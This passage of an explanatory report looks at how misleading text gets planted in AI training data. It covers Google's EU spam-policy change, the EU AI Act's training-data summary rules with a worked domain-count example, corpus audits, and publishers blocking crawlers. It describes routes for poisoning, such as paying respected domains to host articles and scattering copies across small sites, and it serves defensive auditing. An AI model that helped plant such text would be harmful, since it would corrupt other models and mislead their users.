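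*Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 August 2026 Google stopped applying manual spam demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, hoping to settle a case. The policy did not change elsewhere, so a newspaper that sells space to outside contributors may keep a better position in European search results than in American ones. The publishers have a reasonable complaint, since many earn money from legitimate partnerships, but the change also benefits anyone who pays a respected domain to host misleading articles.

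### What developers must disclose in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum contents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must name the large public datasets they used, and for text they scraped from the web, they must name their crawlers and give the period of collection.

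They must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

The 10% rule could make a large developer disclose even fairly small sites. Suppose it scraped 3 billion pages of similar length from 50 million domains, an average of 60 pages each. No more than a tenth of the domains can have ten times the average, so every domain with more than 600 pages must be on the list. An outsider could search the list for known propaganda sites. The rule for smaller companies would limit the same list to the 1,000 largest domains, which would include few suspect sites.

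The summary is meant mainly for copyright holders, and it omits information that someone looking for planted text would need. It ranks domains by what the developer scraped, which may differ from what remained after filtering. Copies scattered over thousands of small sites would not appear. Developers can also describe some private datasets in general terms if those datasets are not publicly known.

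Naming public datasets may be more useful. If a company discloses that it used FineWeb, an auditor can download FineWeb and search for exact sentences. Graf and colleagues point out that more openness can also help people who want to plant text, because they can study published filters, but leave open how much it would help them. The benefit to defenders is much clearer, since independent audits of a corpus depend on access to it.

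### The publishers' choice

Filters can only select from what crawlers collect, so they cannot replace missing reliable reporting. Waight and colleagues note that traditional producers of high-quality text are making it harder to access, while governments have long made their own text free. In one comparison, nearly half of the reputable news sites bar Common Crawl's crawler, compared with about 3% of misinformation sites.

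Publishers have good reasons to block AI crawlers. A newspaper that admits them gives its work to companies that may pay nothing and whose chatbots may replace visits to its site, while the benefit of a better corpus goes mostly to other people. If a subject has 40 reliable articles and 10 planted ones, the planted share is 20%. That share barely changes if one newspaper withdraws an article, but it rises to 33% if half of the reliable articles disappear.

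A publisher can use its robots.txt file to admit crawlers to some parts of its site and exclude them from others. A newspaper could admit them only to its fact-checks and corrections, which are the pages most likely to contradict a planted claim and probably bring in little subscription income.

Licensing is another solution, and some publishers already allow crawlers from companies they have agreements with. But the text then reaches only the developers who can pay. Developers who depend on Common Crawl would still lack it, and DFRLab considers them the least likely to filter their data carefully.
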